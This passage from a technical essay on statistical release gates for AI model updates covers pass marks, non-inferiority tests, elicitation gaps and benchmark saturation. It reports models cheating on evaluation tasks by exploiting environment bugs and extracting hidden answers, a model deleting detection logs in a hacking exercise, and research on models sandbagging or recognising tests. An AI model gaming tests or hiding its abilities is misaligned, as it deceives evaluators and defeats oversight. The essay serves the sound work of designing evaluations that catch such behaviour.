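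| Slow checks before release | New elicitation, a reading of failed attempts, and expert red teaming where the change or earlier results call for it | The update goes to a full reassessment | Nobody |
| Release decision | A review of all results, including invalid runs and missing tests | The update waits | Nobody may waive missing evidence; an executive outside product development makes the decision |

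Nobody needs the power to waive a valid failure, because the developer can still release a failed update through a full reassessment. The rule delays the release, but it also removes the temptation to treat an inconvenient result as a flaky test.

Google lets urgent software fixes ship after a minimal set of tests. A model developer might want the same exception to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, but retraining the model under time pressure could introduce new problems. The developer can usually respond faster by tightening a filter or returning to an earlier approved version, then retrain the model and put it through the normal test stages.

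## Setting the pass marks

Each test needs a pass mark, and the developer has to set it before seeing the update's scores. A developer who sets it afterwards can choose one that the update meets.

### Ceilings and comparisons

The simplest criterion is a *fixed ceiling*, under which an update passes if it scores below a set level. OpenAI's Critical-level thresholds of 30% and 90% in biology are ceilings. They are based on a judgement about danger, as a release test should be, but a single update could raise the score from 5% to 29% and still pass. A ceiling also makes no allowance for measurement error, so a model with a true success rate of 33% could score 29% and pass.

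A developer can instead require *no material increase* over the reference model, so the update's score may exceed the reference's only by a small tolerated amount. This rule catches a large increase even when the score stays far below the ceiling. It also works when nobody can agree which score is dangerous. However, it doesn't show how close the reference model already was to being dangerous.

The developer can also *lower the ceiling by a safety margin*. The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin when signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues list what the margin should allow for, including gains in capability after the assessment, weak elicitation, and safeguards that people get around. They don't say how large the margin should be.

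The table applies all three criteria to invented scores and ignores measurement error for now. The ceiling is 30%, the tolerated rise is 3 points and the safety margin is 8 points.

| Reference and update | Ceiling of 30% | Rise of at most 3 points | Ceiling lowered to 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, then 12% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 28%, then 28% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 18%, then 20% | Pass | Pass | Pass |

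A gate should require both the comparison and the lowered ceiling, since each catches a case that the other misses. If the reference model is already above one threshold, as GPT-5.6 Sol was with the High threshold in biology, the lowered ceiling applies to the next threshold up.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A score is an estimate, because the suite contains a sample of the questions that experts could have written and a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

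Developers often deal with this by checking whether a difference is statistically significant. In the August system card, for example, OpenAI describes models as performing comparably on disallowed content when it finds "no statistically significant difference". In a release gate, this convention would wrongly let the developer assume that nothing had changed until the data showed otherwise. Small tests rarely find significant differences, so updates would pass more easily the less the developer tested them.

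A *non-inferiority test*, which researchers use to show that a new drug is not materially worse than an old one, reverses the burden. The developer assumes that the update is too dangerous, and the update passes only if the data exclude a rise as large as the margin:

(update's score − reference's score) + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured difference and the true one. The factor 1.645 makes this a one-sided 95% test, so an update whose true rise equals the margin would pass by luck about 5% of the time.

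OpenAI's test on unpublished laboratory procedures has 156 questions and a threshold of 36.4%. Suppose that the reference and the update both score 36% on a test of this size, and that the testers treat the two sets of answers as independent:

standard error = √(2 × 0.36 × 0.64 / 156) ≈ 5.4 points

largest rise the data can't exclude ≈ 1.645 × 5.4 ≈ 9 points

The scores are identical, yet the update could really be almost 9 points better. It would pass a significance test but fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points. The significance test would detect a true 5-point rise less than one time in four. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect *power*, and to reach 80% power the developer would need about 1,170 questions for each version:

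(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.41 × 0.59) / 0.05² ≈ 1,170

The non-inferiority test needs almost as many, about 1,140, to give an unchanged update an 80% chance of passing.

A real drawback is that harmless updates will fail when too few questions have been written. But an update that fails for lack of data has not been shown to have a dangerous gain, and the developer can respond by collecting more data or assessing that category in depth. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a testing system that makes this distinction. It evaluates each condition as true, false or unknown, and the user decides beforehand whether "unknown" counts as a pass. In a release gate, "unknown" should count as a failure.

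The developer shouldn't widen the margin to suit a small test. The margin is a judgement about how much extra ability would matter, which doesn't depend on the number of questions in the test. The Code's test for "similarly safe" models allows only a "negligible margin of error", and a 9-point margin would be hard to call negligible.

### Paired answers and grouped questions

Developers can get much more out of the same questions by *pairing* the answers. Instead of comparing two averages, they look at each question and count where the update gained a correct answer and where it lost one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for this and recommends publishing the paired differences with their standard errors. If *g* is the share of questions gained, *l* the share lost and *n* the number of questions:

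standard error = √((*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²) / *n*)

Pairing helps most when the two versions are alike, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add almost no noise. The table again uses an assumed score of 36% for both versions.

| Questions on which only one version is correct | Rise that 156 questions can't exclude | Questions needed for a 5-point margin at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
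| 46% (answers unrelated) | 8.9 points | 1,140 |
| 20% | 5.9 points | 495 |
| 10% | 4.2 points | 250 |

Grouped questions work in the opposite direction. The 156 laboratory questions come from 52 procedures, with three questions on each, and a model that understands a procedure will probably do well on all three. If *m* is the size of each group and *r* the correlation between results within a group, the effective number of questions is roughly:

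*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 156 questions provide only as much information as 78 independent ones, and in the unpaired example the largest rise that testers can't rule out grows from 9 points to nearly 13. Testers can allow for this by treating each procedure, rather than each question, as the unit when they calculate the standard error.

The correction can be large. According to *evalci*, standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same item can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small, which means the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The same paper describes a check called the *null test*, in which testers compare two samples from one model. If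 a gate often finds a difference between two samples from the reference model, the testers have underestimated the noise.

Whether tasks are independent matters less when a score is far below the ceiling. OpenAI's DNA design test has 550 tasks, 50 for each of 11 proteins, and Sol scored 12.55% in August. If the tasks are independent, Sol's true rate is probably below 15%. Even if each protein counts as a single observation, the upper limit is only about 29%, far below the 90% ceiling. Comparing Sol with its July version is harder. The July version scored 13.7%, and if the tasks are independent, the data would rule out a true rise of more than about 2 points. If results for the same protein tend to move together, that limit could be much higher, and readers would need the results for each protein to calculate it.

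### When the model never succeeds

Some agent tasks are so hard that the model fails every attempt. Sol failed two of OpenAI's cyber range scenarios in all 16 attempts, but this doesn't mean that its success rate was zero. The highest true rate *p* that would still produce 16 failures at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − *p*)¹⁶ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 17%

An attacker who can keep trying would find a 17% success rate very useful. Testers would need to see 299 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%.

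A pass-or-fail result over 16 attempts is also a poor basis for comparing versions. A model that succeeds once gets the same "pass" as one that succeeds every time, so an update could make a model far more reliable without changing its result. At low success rates, the result can depend largely on chance. A model that has a 4% chance of succeeding on each attempt would pass 48% of the time. On the firewall evasion scenario, GPT-5.3 Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 passed and Sol failed. Four models with the same low success rate could easily produce this sequence, although their abilities may really have risen and fallen. A gate should therefore record the number of successes in each scenario.

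### Running many tests at once

Suppose a suite has 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on an update that doesn't increase dangerous capabilities. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer that sees an alarm on most harmless updates will soon be tempted to ignore the alarms.

The usual remedy is to set a lower false-alarm rate for each test, such as 0.25%. In a gate that tests for significant rises, this would let more real rises through. OpenAI's majority rule also reduces false alarms, but a single real crossing does not trigger it.

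Non-inferiority tests avoid this trade-off. If an update must pass all 20 tests, a dangerous one has to pass the test that covers its dangerous skill, and its chance of doing so by luck stays at about 5% however many other tests there are. But harmless updates become more likely to fail as tests are added. If an update with unchanged capabilities has an 80% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all 20 is about 1% (0.8²⁰). To have a 90% chance of passing them all, it would need a 99.5% chance on each. With a 5-point margin, that takes about 3,260 questions per test with independent scoring, or about 1,410 with paired scoring if the versions differ on 20% of questions.

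A few large tests are more practical than many small ones, as long as the developer merges only questions that measure the same skill.

Retakes need limits as well, because a dangerous update with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck has almost a 10% chance if it can take a fresh version after failing. The developer can keep the total near 5% by setting the pass mark so that the chance is 2.5% on each attempt.

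### How small rises accumulate

If every update may score up to 2 points more than its predecessor, twelve monthly updates can add 24 points in a year without breaking the rule. Drug researchers call a similar problem *bio-creep*. When each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, approved drugs can gradually get worse.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the problem for diagnostic software with a margin of 5 points. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure, such as sensitivity, and 1.25 points better on another, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. When the policy compared each version only with the last one approved, it kept approving new versions until both measures were significantly below their starting values. Requiring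 each version to be acceptable against every earlier approved version limited the decline.

For a release gate, the limit should come from a fixed reference model. Suppose the reference scores 28%, the margin is 5 points, and each update's true score is 1 point higher than the last. With 600 paired questions and updates that differ from the reference on 20% of them, the allowance for error is 3 points. The first update passes because 1 + 3 is less than 5. The third fails because 3 + 3 is more than 5, although it is only 1 point above its predecessor. Later versions will probably also differ from the reference on more questions, which widens the allowance and makes passing harder. This is reasonable because an old assessment becomes weaker evidence as the model changes.

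In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a policy of comparing updates only with the original version allowed the software to improve for a while and then lose most of those gains. This is less of a problem for a gate, because if a dangerous capability score falls and later returns to the reference level, the developer has already assessed that level. Comparing with the latest release is still useful for spotting a sudden jump.

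A fixed reference doesn't prevent mistakes from accumulating over repeated tests. If twelve updates were exactly at the margin, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 46%. Feng and colleagues handle this with an error budget. In their simulations, one policy limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points, and each new test used up part of that allowance. A developer that wanted to keep the total risk at 5% over twelve updates could allow about 0.4% for each, but it would then need roughly twice as many questions to keep the same power.

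### How a hidden test wears out

Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully protect a test, because a team learns something about them from every result. Even if nobody cheats, a team that trains five versions at the margin, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, and releases whichever one passes has a 23% chance of getting at least one through.

Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* that entrants in machine learning competitions can inflate their scores on a hidden test set by submitting answers repeatedly and seeing the score each time. In their attack, an entrant submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. They tried this with 4,000 hidden answers behind the public score and 8,000 more held back. The combined list scored well on the 4,000 but no better than chance on the 8,000. Under the usual scoring system,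 this inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so four times as many submissions can double it.

The *Ladder* method reports a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so entrants can't learn from small random differences. The worst-case error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions. This protection depends on counting all of an entrant's submissions together. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden answers needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts one participant uses. Several teams at the same developer should therefore share one allowance.

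The Ladder guarantees only that the best score so far is accurate. A release gate needs an accurate score for each version it might approve, which makes ease.ml/ci the closer model. Its user states a condition on the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy or the share of answers that changed, along with the tolerated error, the reliability and the number of evaluations. The system then calculates how many test questions it needs. To estimate one score within *e*, with failure probability *f*, over *H* evaluations that each return a pass or a fail:

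questions = (ln(1/*f*) + *H* × ln 2) / (2*e*²)

The term with *H* is there because *H* results can form 2ᴴ different sequences, and the estimate must hold for whatever model the developer builds after any of them. Renggli and colleagues give these figures for 32 evaluations at 99.99% reliability:

| Estimate | No feedback to the developer | Pass or fail after each evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One score, within 5 points | 2,536 | 6,279 |
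| One score, within 1 point | 63,381 | 156,956 |
| Difference between two versions, within 5 points | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| Difference between two versions, within 1 point | 267,385 | 641,684 |

Pairing also helps here. If the versions differ on at most 10% of answers, about 67,000 questions are enough to measure the difference to within 1 point with feedback. People need to grade only the questions on which the answers differ, about 2,200 for each update. This works well for multiple-choice tests but reduces the work little when models write free-form answers, because those are rarely identical.

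The formulas assume the worst case, so a release test could accept less certainty. But even at 95% reliability over twelve updates, estimating a single score within 5 points takes about 2,260 questions, while OpenAI's largest High-level biology test has 350. Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels practical because two to four engineers could produce that many in a day at two seconds per label, but experts can't write virology questions that fast.

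A developer with a small suite therefore has to limit how often it uses the suite. The ease.ml/ci system counts evaluations and raises an alarm when the test set reaches its limit. It can also replace the set as soon as a model passes, which lowers the required sample size to the "no feedback" figures. For a release test, a separate evaluation team could keep the questions and detailed scores to itself, tell the training team only whether the update passed, and limit the number of attempts.

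### Fixing the scoring rules first

All these calculations assume that testers agree on what counts as a success. METR (2026) ran into trouble with this in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

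| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. The Decoder points out that Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, which puts Sol either below it or far above it, depending on the method. A gate with a 16-hour ceiling would have passed Sol under METR's standard method and stopped it under the other two, so a developer who could choose the method after the test could have chosen the outcome.

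Whether to count a success achieved by an unintended method depends on the test. Finding the answer key to a research task is little evidence that a model can do research, but in a hacking test, breaking out of the intended exercise may be the skill that worries the testers. In one cyber range scenario, GPT-5.5 triggered the network's detection software and then deleted the logs with a bypass that earlier models hadn't tried. OpenAI counted that as a pass, which seems right. A cautious release test would count disputed successes unless reviewers could show that the trick would be useless outside the test.

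The developer also has to decide in advance how to treat missing results. Sol's pass rate of 83.3% on the cyber range excludes the one scenario without a result. The rate would have been 76.9% if that scenario had been counted as a failure, and 84.6% if it had been counted as a success. The differences are small here, but excluding missing results or counting them as failures makes it easier for an update to clear the gate when the test breaks down.

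## Measuring what the updated model can really do

A score depends on the test set-up as well as the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. With a different layer of software between the model and the puzzles, it scored 99.9%, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated the model.

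This shortfall is called the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026) traces concern about it to Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Apollo observed in 2024 that models which fail a task without tools often succeed in a better set-up. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows what the best possible set-up would achieve. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's score as a lower bound on what its model can do.

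The gap between a model's measured and actual capabilities can be larger than the changes a release test is meant to catch. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation was equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute. That exceeds the fourfold gain that triggered a comprehensive assessment under Anthropic's former policy.

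### Why updates make the gap worse

Testers choose a set-up to suit the models they have at the time. They might write prompts that the reference model follows well and set the token limit just above the point where it stops making progress. Freezing that set-up makes every later score comparable with the first. But an updated model that can keep making progress for longer will run out of tokens soon after the point where the reference model stops, so the two will get similar scores.

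In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. The newer models' advantage came mainly from solving harder problems and solving them more reliably. A small fixed budget would have hidden part of this advantage.

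The way testers divide the budget can also favour one version. They can spend it on one long attempt, or split it across ten short ones and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts gave a better average score on all five benchmarks where they compared the two, but that newer models generally gained less from the split. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though this result comes from only 12 problems and could be partly luck. Still, a suite that relies on many short attempts because they suited the reference model could understate what its successor can do.

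Keeping the token limit fixed across updates can also make an update look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra does better than GPT-6 Astra on long office projects while using 22% fewer output tokens. Under a tight limit, a more efficient model could finish tasks on which its predecessor ran out of tokens, even if both would succeed with a higher limit. This error is less serious in a release test because it leads to an unnecessary investigation rather than an unsafe release.

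If testers improve the set-up for the updated model, they get a better estimate of its abilities. But they can't tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the set-up unless they also run the reference model in the new set-up.

### Testing both models in both set-ups

Testers can fix this with a *two-by-two design*, running the old and new models in both the old and new set-ups. In an invented example, a developer has trained an update to keep track of long projects, and testers measure how often each model completes an attack on a practice network. The old, frozen set-up gives the model a plain command line and 500,000 tokens. The new, improved one gives it 10 million tokens, a debugger, and a notes file to reread when its working memory fills up.

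| | Frozen set-up | Improved set-up | Gain from the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 12% | 15% | 3 points |
| Update | 12% | 31% | 19 points |
| Rise from reference to update | 0 points | 16 points | |

The frozen set-up shows no difference between the two models because most of the attacks take more than the 500,000 tokens it allows. Both models complete the short attacks and run out of tokens on the rest. With a higher token limit, the reference model still loses track of what it has tried, while the updated model keeps going.

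Suppose the gate allows a rise of 3 points and has a ceiling of 30%, which a safety margin lowers to 22%. If we ignore measurement error, the update passes easily in the frozen set-up and fails both criteria in the improved one. Comparing the reference's old score of 12% with the update's new score of 31% would also have stopped the release, but 3 points of that difference would have come from the better set-up rather than the update.

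If both models had scored 28% in the improved set-up, the update would be no more dangerous than the reference. But the developer would have learned that the reference model is above the lowered ceiling, despite its recorded score of 12%. The developer would then need to reassess both the update and the reference model, which people are already using.

Testers can also miss a real gain if they put less work into the update than into the reference model, for example by spending two months adjusting prompts for the reference model and two days for the update. The safest approach is to spend the same number of hours on each model and compare their best scores. Testers should adjust the set-up on practice tasks and take the scores from separate ones, because the best of 20 set-ups will score well partly by luck on the tasks used to choose it.

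The frozen runs are still useful because they are quick and give a continuous record across many versions, but they aren't enough on their own to clear an update for release.

### Methods from cheapest to most expensive

Letting a model try again is usually the easiest way to improve its score, since it needs no new software. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer, average scores rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it wasn't.

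A test should give the model the feedback that an attacker would have. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, so a cyber test can reasonably tell the model whether its attempt succeeded and let it try again. A novice with ten suggestions for fixing a failed laboratory procedure may not know which one is right, so scoring the model on the best of the ten would overstate how much it had helped.

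More reasoning time requires more computing power but little staff time. In August, OpenAI ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get what it called "an upper bound of capabilities". This setting is sensible, but it covers only one way to get more out of a model. A user with better tools or more attempts could still exceed the measured score.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gained when the total token budget rose from the top of the range that published tests typically use:

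| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench, medical advice | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

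The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores hardly changed, even with more than 600 times the usual budget. In a separate set of hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget didn't show the most they could do.

Engineers have to build and debug better tools. AISI's list includes access to a command line or the internet, a program that guides the model through a task in stages, and groups of models that criticise one another's work. A tool made for one model may not suit another, so the developer can't assume that tools built for an earlier model will show the full abilities of the updated one.

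An update that refuses more often can appear less capable, because testers normally count a refused task as a failure. On a multiple-choice test, they can instead count every refusal as a correct answer, as OpenAI did in August. But if a model refuses at the second step of a ten-step agent task, testers can't tell whether it could have completed the other eight, so they need a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, reports GPT-6 Astra's cyber results under a special form of access called Daybreak Blue instead of the default configuration. A developer that removes refusals through extra training should check that the training hasn't damaged other abilities, since that would also lower the score.

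The most demanding method is to fine-tune a copy of the model on correct examples of the dangerous task. Experts may have to write the examples, and the developer must protect the resulting model from theft. But fine-tuning can bring out abilities that testers have failed to elicit with prompts.

### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Testers rarely know the full extent of a model's abilities, so they can't easily judge whether an elicitation method has worked. Researchers have dealt with this by deliberately hiding an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

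The experiments used small models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, on tasks such as programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains little information.

The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When Greenblatt and colleagues used examples written by a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but often remained far below its full ability, however many examples they used. Testers can easily get examples from the reference model, but if the update is much better, those examples may not reveal the difference. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar criticism of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model.

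Without good examples, testers can use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever it gets something right. This also recovered most of the hidden ability in some tasks. It failed in mathematics when the locked model was imitating one so weak at the subject that it almost never produced a correct answer to reward. Dangerous tasks could pose the same problem, because a model that never completes an attack never earns a reward, though partial credit for completed steps would help.

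In these experiments the researchers knew which models had hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models and another team had to work out which were underperforming. Two were underperforming, and the other three had harmless quirks, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals, the second team had classified only one model correctly. It spent another 80 hours with permission to train the models and got two right, which is still worse than guessing.

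Yet fine-tuning on one correct example of the test task restored the full performance of both underperforming models. This didn't show which models were hiding capabilities, because some of the harmless models improved too. The result is still good enough for a release gate, which depends on how well the model performs after fine-tuning, not on why it performed badly before.

The underperforming models were hardest to detect when they imitated a real, weaker model. A gate is especially vulnerable to this because an update is expected to perform much like its predecessor. If the update copied the reference model's level of performance, the gate would show no change.

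Training the models not to refuse didn't restore the hidden ability, and neither did fine-tuning them on tasks where they weren't underperforming. Evaluators who remove refusals and fine-tune a model on harmless programming problems may therefore still miss a hidden ability in biology.

Newer work hasn't displaced fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that uses about 40 paired recordings of honest performance and underperformance to alter the model's internal signals. Testers can make these recordings only if they already have a way to get honest performance, such as the password. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that its own techniques need access to the weights, and that fine-tuning already works when testers have that access. In November, *Eliciting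 sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still called fine-tuning the most widely adopted method.

These results give good reason to include fine-tuning in a release test, but they don't guarantee that it will find every hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model locked with a password, a simple switch that researchers added on purpose, may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, small models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training took 2 to 4 times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned to hide it later.

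Developers can also object that fine-tuning measures the wrong thing, because most users can't retrain a hosted model and thousands of expert examples might teach it something it couldn't do before. Using only a handful of examples reduces the second problem, since they are much less likely to teach a model virology than to show it what kind of answer the testers want. The developer can also give the reference model the same training and compare the two. If both improve equally, the improvement comes from the training rather than the update.

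### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. When researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it showed this about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. When they suppressed some of the internal signals connected with evaluation awareness, the model behaved worse in some cases.

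That evidence concerns behaviour, where recognising a test can make a model more careful. Deliberately underperforming on a capability test goes further. thezvi worried that GPT-6.2 Astra might do this, though mostly out of general concern rather than because of its scores. The model showed more awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra and scored slightly lower on the High-level biology tests, but chance or more frequent refusals could also explain the difference in scores. To check, OpenAI could fine-tune both models on a few correct answers and see whether GPT-6.2 Astra improves more.

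A September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that the absence of observed failures should be read alongside the company's findings on evaluation awareness. Evaluators running a release test should interpret their results the same way and record how often each version appears to recognise that it is being tested.

### What a gate can demand

A release test can require a stated *elicitation budget*, evidence that more effort had stopped improving the model's results, and a margin for any remaining elicitation gap, but it cannot require proof that the gap has closed.

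The budget should list the methods, staff hours, tokens, attempts, tools and training examples that testers used on each model, and justify each amount based on who might misuse the model. A government laboratory would justify a very different budget from a criminal with a stolen credit card. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's framework only half marks here because it listed methods such as fine-tuning without showing that they matched the efforts of likely attackers. European law may set a minimum, since a full assessment under the Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art elicitation.

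To see whether more effort would have helped, testers can plot the score against the number of tokens used. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends using finished runs to work out which would have succeeded under a lower token limit, so testers don't need a new run for each point. This works as long as the model didn't adjust its token use to fit the limit it had.

McFadyen and colleagues calculate how steeply the curve is still rising at the largest budget:

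growth per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

They describe remaining growth as weak if it is below 1 point for a tenfold increase, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. Small tests can't show that growth is this weak. Their 71 hacking challenges, with five attempts at each, provide 355 runs. Even if all the runs were independent and none had succeeded in the last doubling, the data would still allow growth of up to 2.8 points for a tenfold increase. Testers would need about 1,000 such runs to bring that limit down to 1 point.

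Reaching the token limit on a failed task doesn't show that the model would have succeeded with more tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but a much larger budget gave it almost no extra successes. The model was probably stuck rather than short of tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* reports a similar result in a test of defending against attacks, where agents often spent extra money on more searches after they had missed the crucial clue.

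A flat curve also shows only that more tokens stopped helping with the set-up tested. The reference model in the invented example might have stopped improving at 500,000 tokens because it had no way to keep notes. The gate should therefore also require testers to log the other methods they tried, including those that failed, and to show that the most recent ones added little.

The margin then has to cover what an attacker could gain beyond the tested budget. For computing power, a developer can make a rough estimate:

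allowance = growth per tenfold increase × log₁₀(attacker's budget / tested budget)

If an updated model scores 12% with 5 million tokens and 13% with 10 million, its score is rising by about 3.3 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, the estimate for an attacker who could use 1 billion tokens, 100 times as many, is 6.6 points higher, or 19.6%. This would leave 1.4 points of an 8-point safety margin to cover better tools, new prompts and failed safeguards.

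The estimate assumes that the curve keeps rising at the same rate, but a new technique could make it much steeper. Developers can check their margins by retesting old reference models a few months later with the best methods then available. If a model gains more than its margin allowed, the developer should widen the margin for the next update and reconsider the releases that relied on the old margin.

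## Evaluations that are saturated or out of date

Better elicitation can raise a score only while the test still contains tasks that the model fails. A test is saturated once models solve nearly all of its tasks. How saturation weakens the release gate depends on how the developer was using the test.

Developers use some tests to rule out danger, reasoning that a dangerous model could do the tasks, so a model that can't isn't dangerous. A model that succeeds may still be harmless, since real attacks are usually harder than test tasks, but the developer can't use the test to clear it. If the developer already treats the model as dangerous, the test is useful only for showing how much more dangerous an update is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.06% on OpenAI's hacking challenges, which left its successors less than 3 points to gain, so a successor far better at hacking could pass a release test that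 allowed a 3-point rise.

A test can stop being able to rule out a dangerous capability long before any model gets full marks. For one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic set a threshold of 0.6, below which it was confident that a model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 0.6124. The tasks could therefore no longer rule out that capability for either model, even though a better model could still score much higher. Developers therefore have to track how close scores are to the threshold as well as to the maximum.

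### How quickly tests wear out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 general benchmarks and compared the best model's score on each with the fifth best:

saturation index = exp(−(score gap / standard error of the gap)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which means the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors. The exact count depends on a debatable choice. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of each benchmark's size, so a test of 400 questions counted as 20. When they used the actual sizes, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking hardly changed.

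The hardest tests have also saturated quickly. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the tests were slightly different, but the changes can't account for most of the 90-point rise.

METR reached the limit of its tasks in May 2026, when it estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a skilled person that long. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be from about 15% to 95%. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

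*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making new benchmarks hard enough that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10%. FrontierMath Tier 4 met that standard and still lasted only 14 months. Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, suggests going further, with questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. The drawback for a release gate is that scores of zero don't show whether a model is close to succeeding.

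Partial credit can reveal progress that a count of complete successes would miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes ExploitBench, which divides an attack on a web browser's code into 16 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more than five steps on average, although it produced only two complete attacks in about 400 attempts. Its successor, Opus 5, averaged about ten steps and produced 99 complete attacks.

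### When a test goes stale

A test can go stale while its scores are still low. The cause determines which mistake the gate will make.

| Cause | Effect on the score | Likely mistake at the gate | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Too high | A false alarm, or a missed gain if only the reference model had seen the answers | Compare old questions with new ones of the same kind |
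| Scoring that rejects correct answers | Too low, with a hidden ceiling | A dangerous update passes | Have experts read the failed attempts |
| Changed threats | None | The update passes a test of the wrong danger | Review the threats on a fixed date |
| Better attack tools | Too low until testers adopt them | A dangerous update passes | Rerun the update and the reference model with the new tools |

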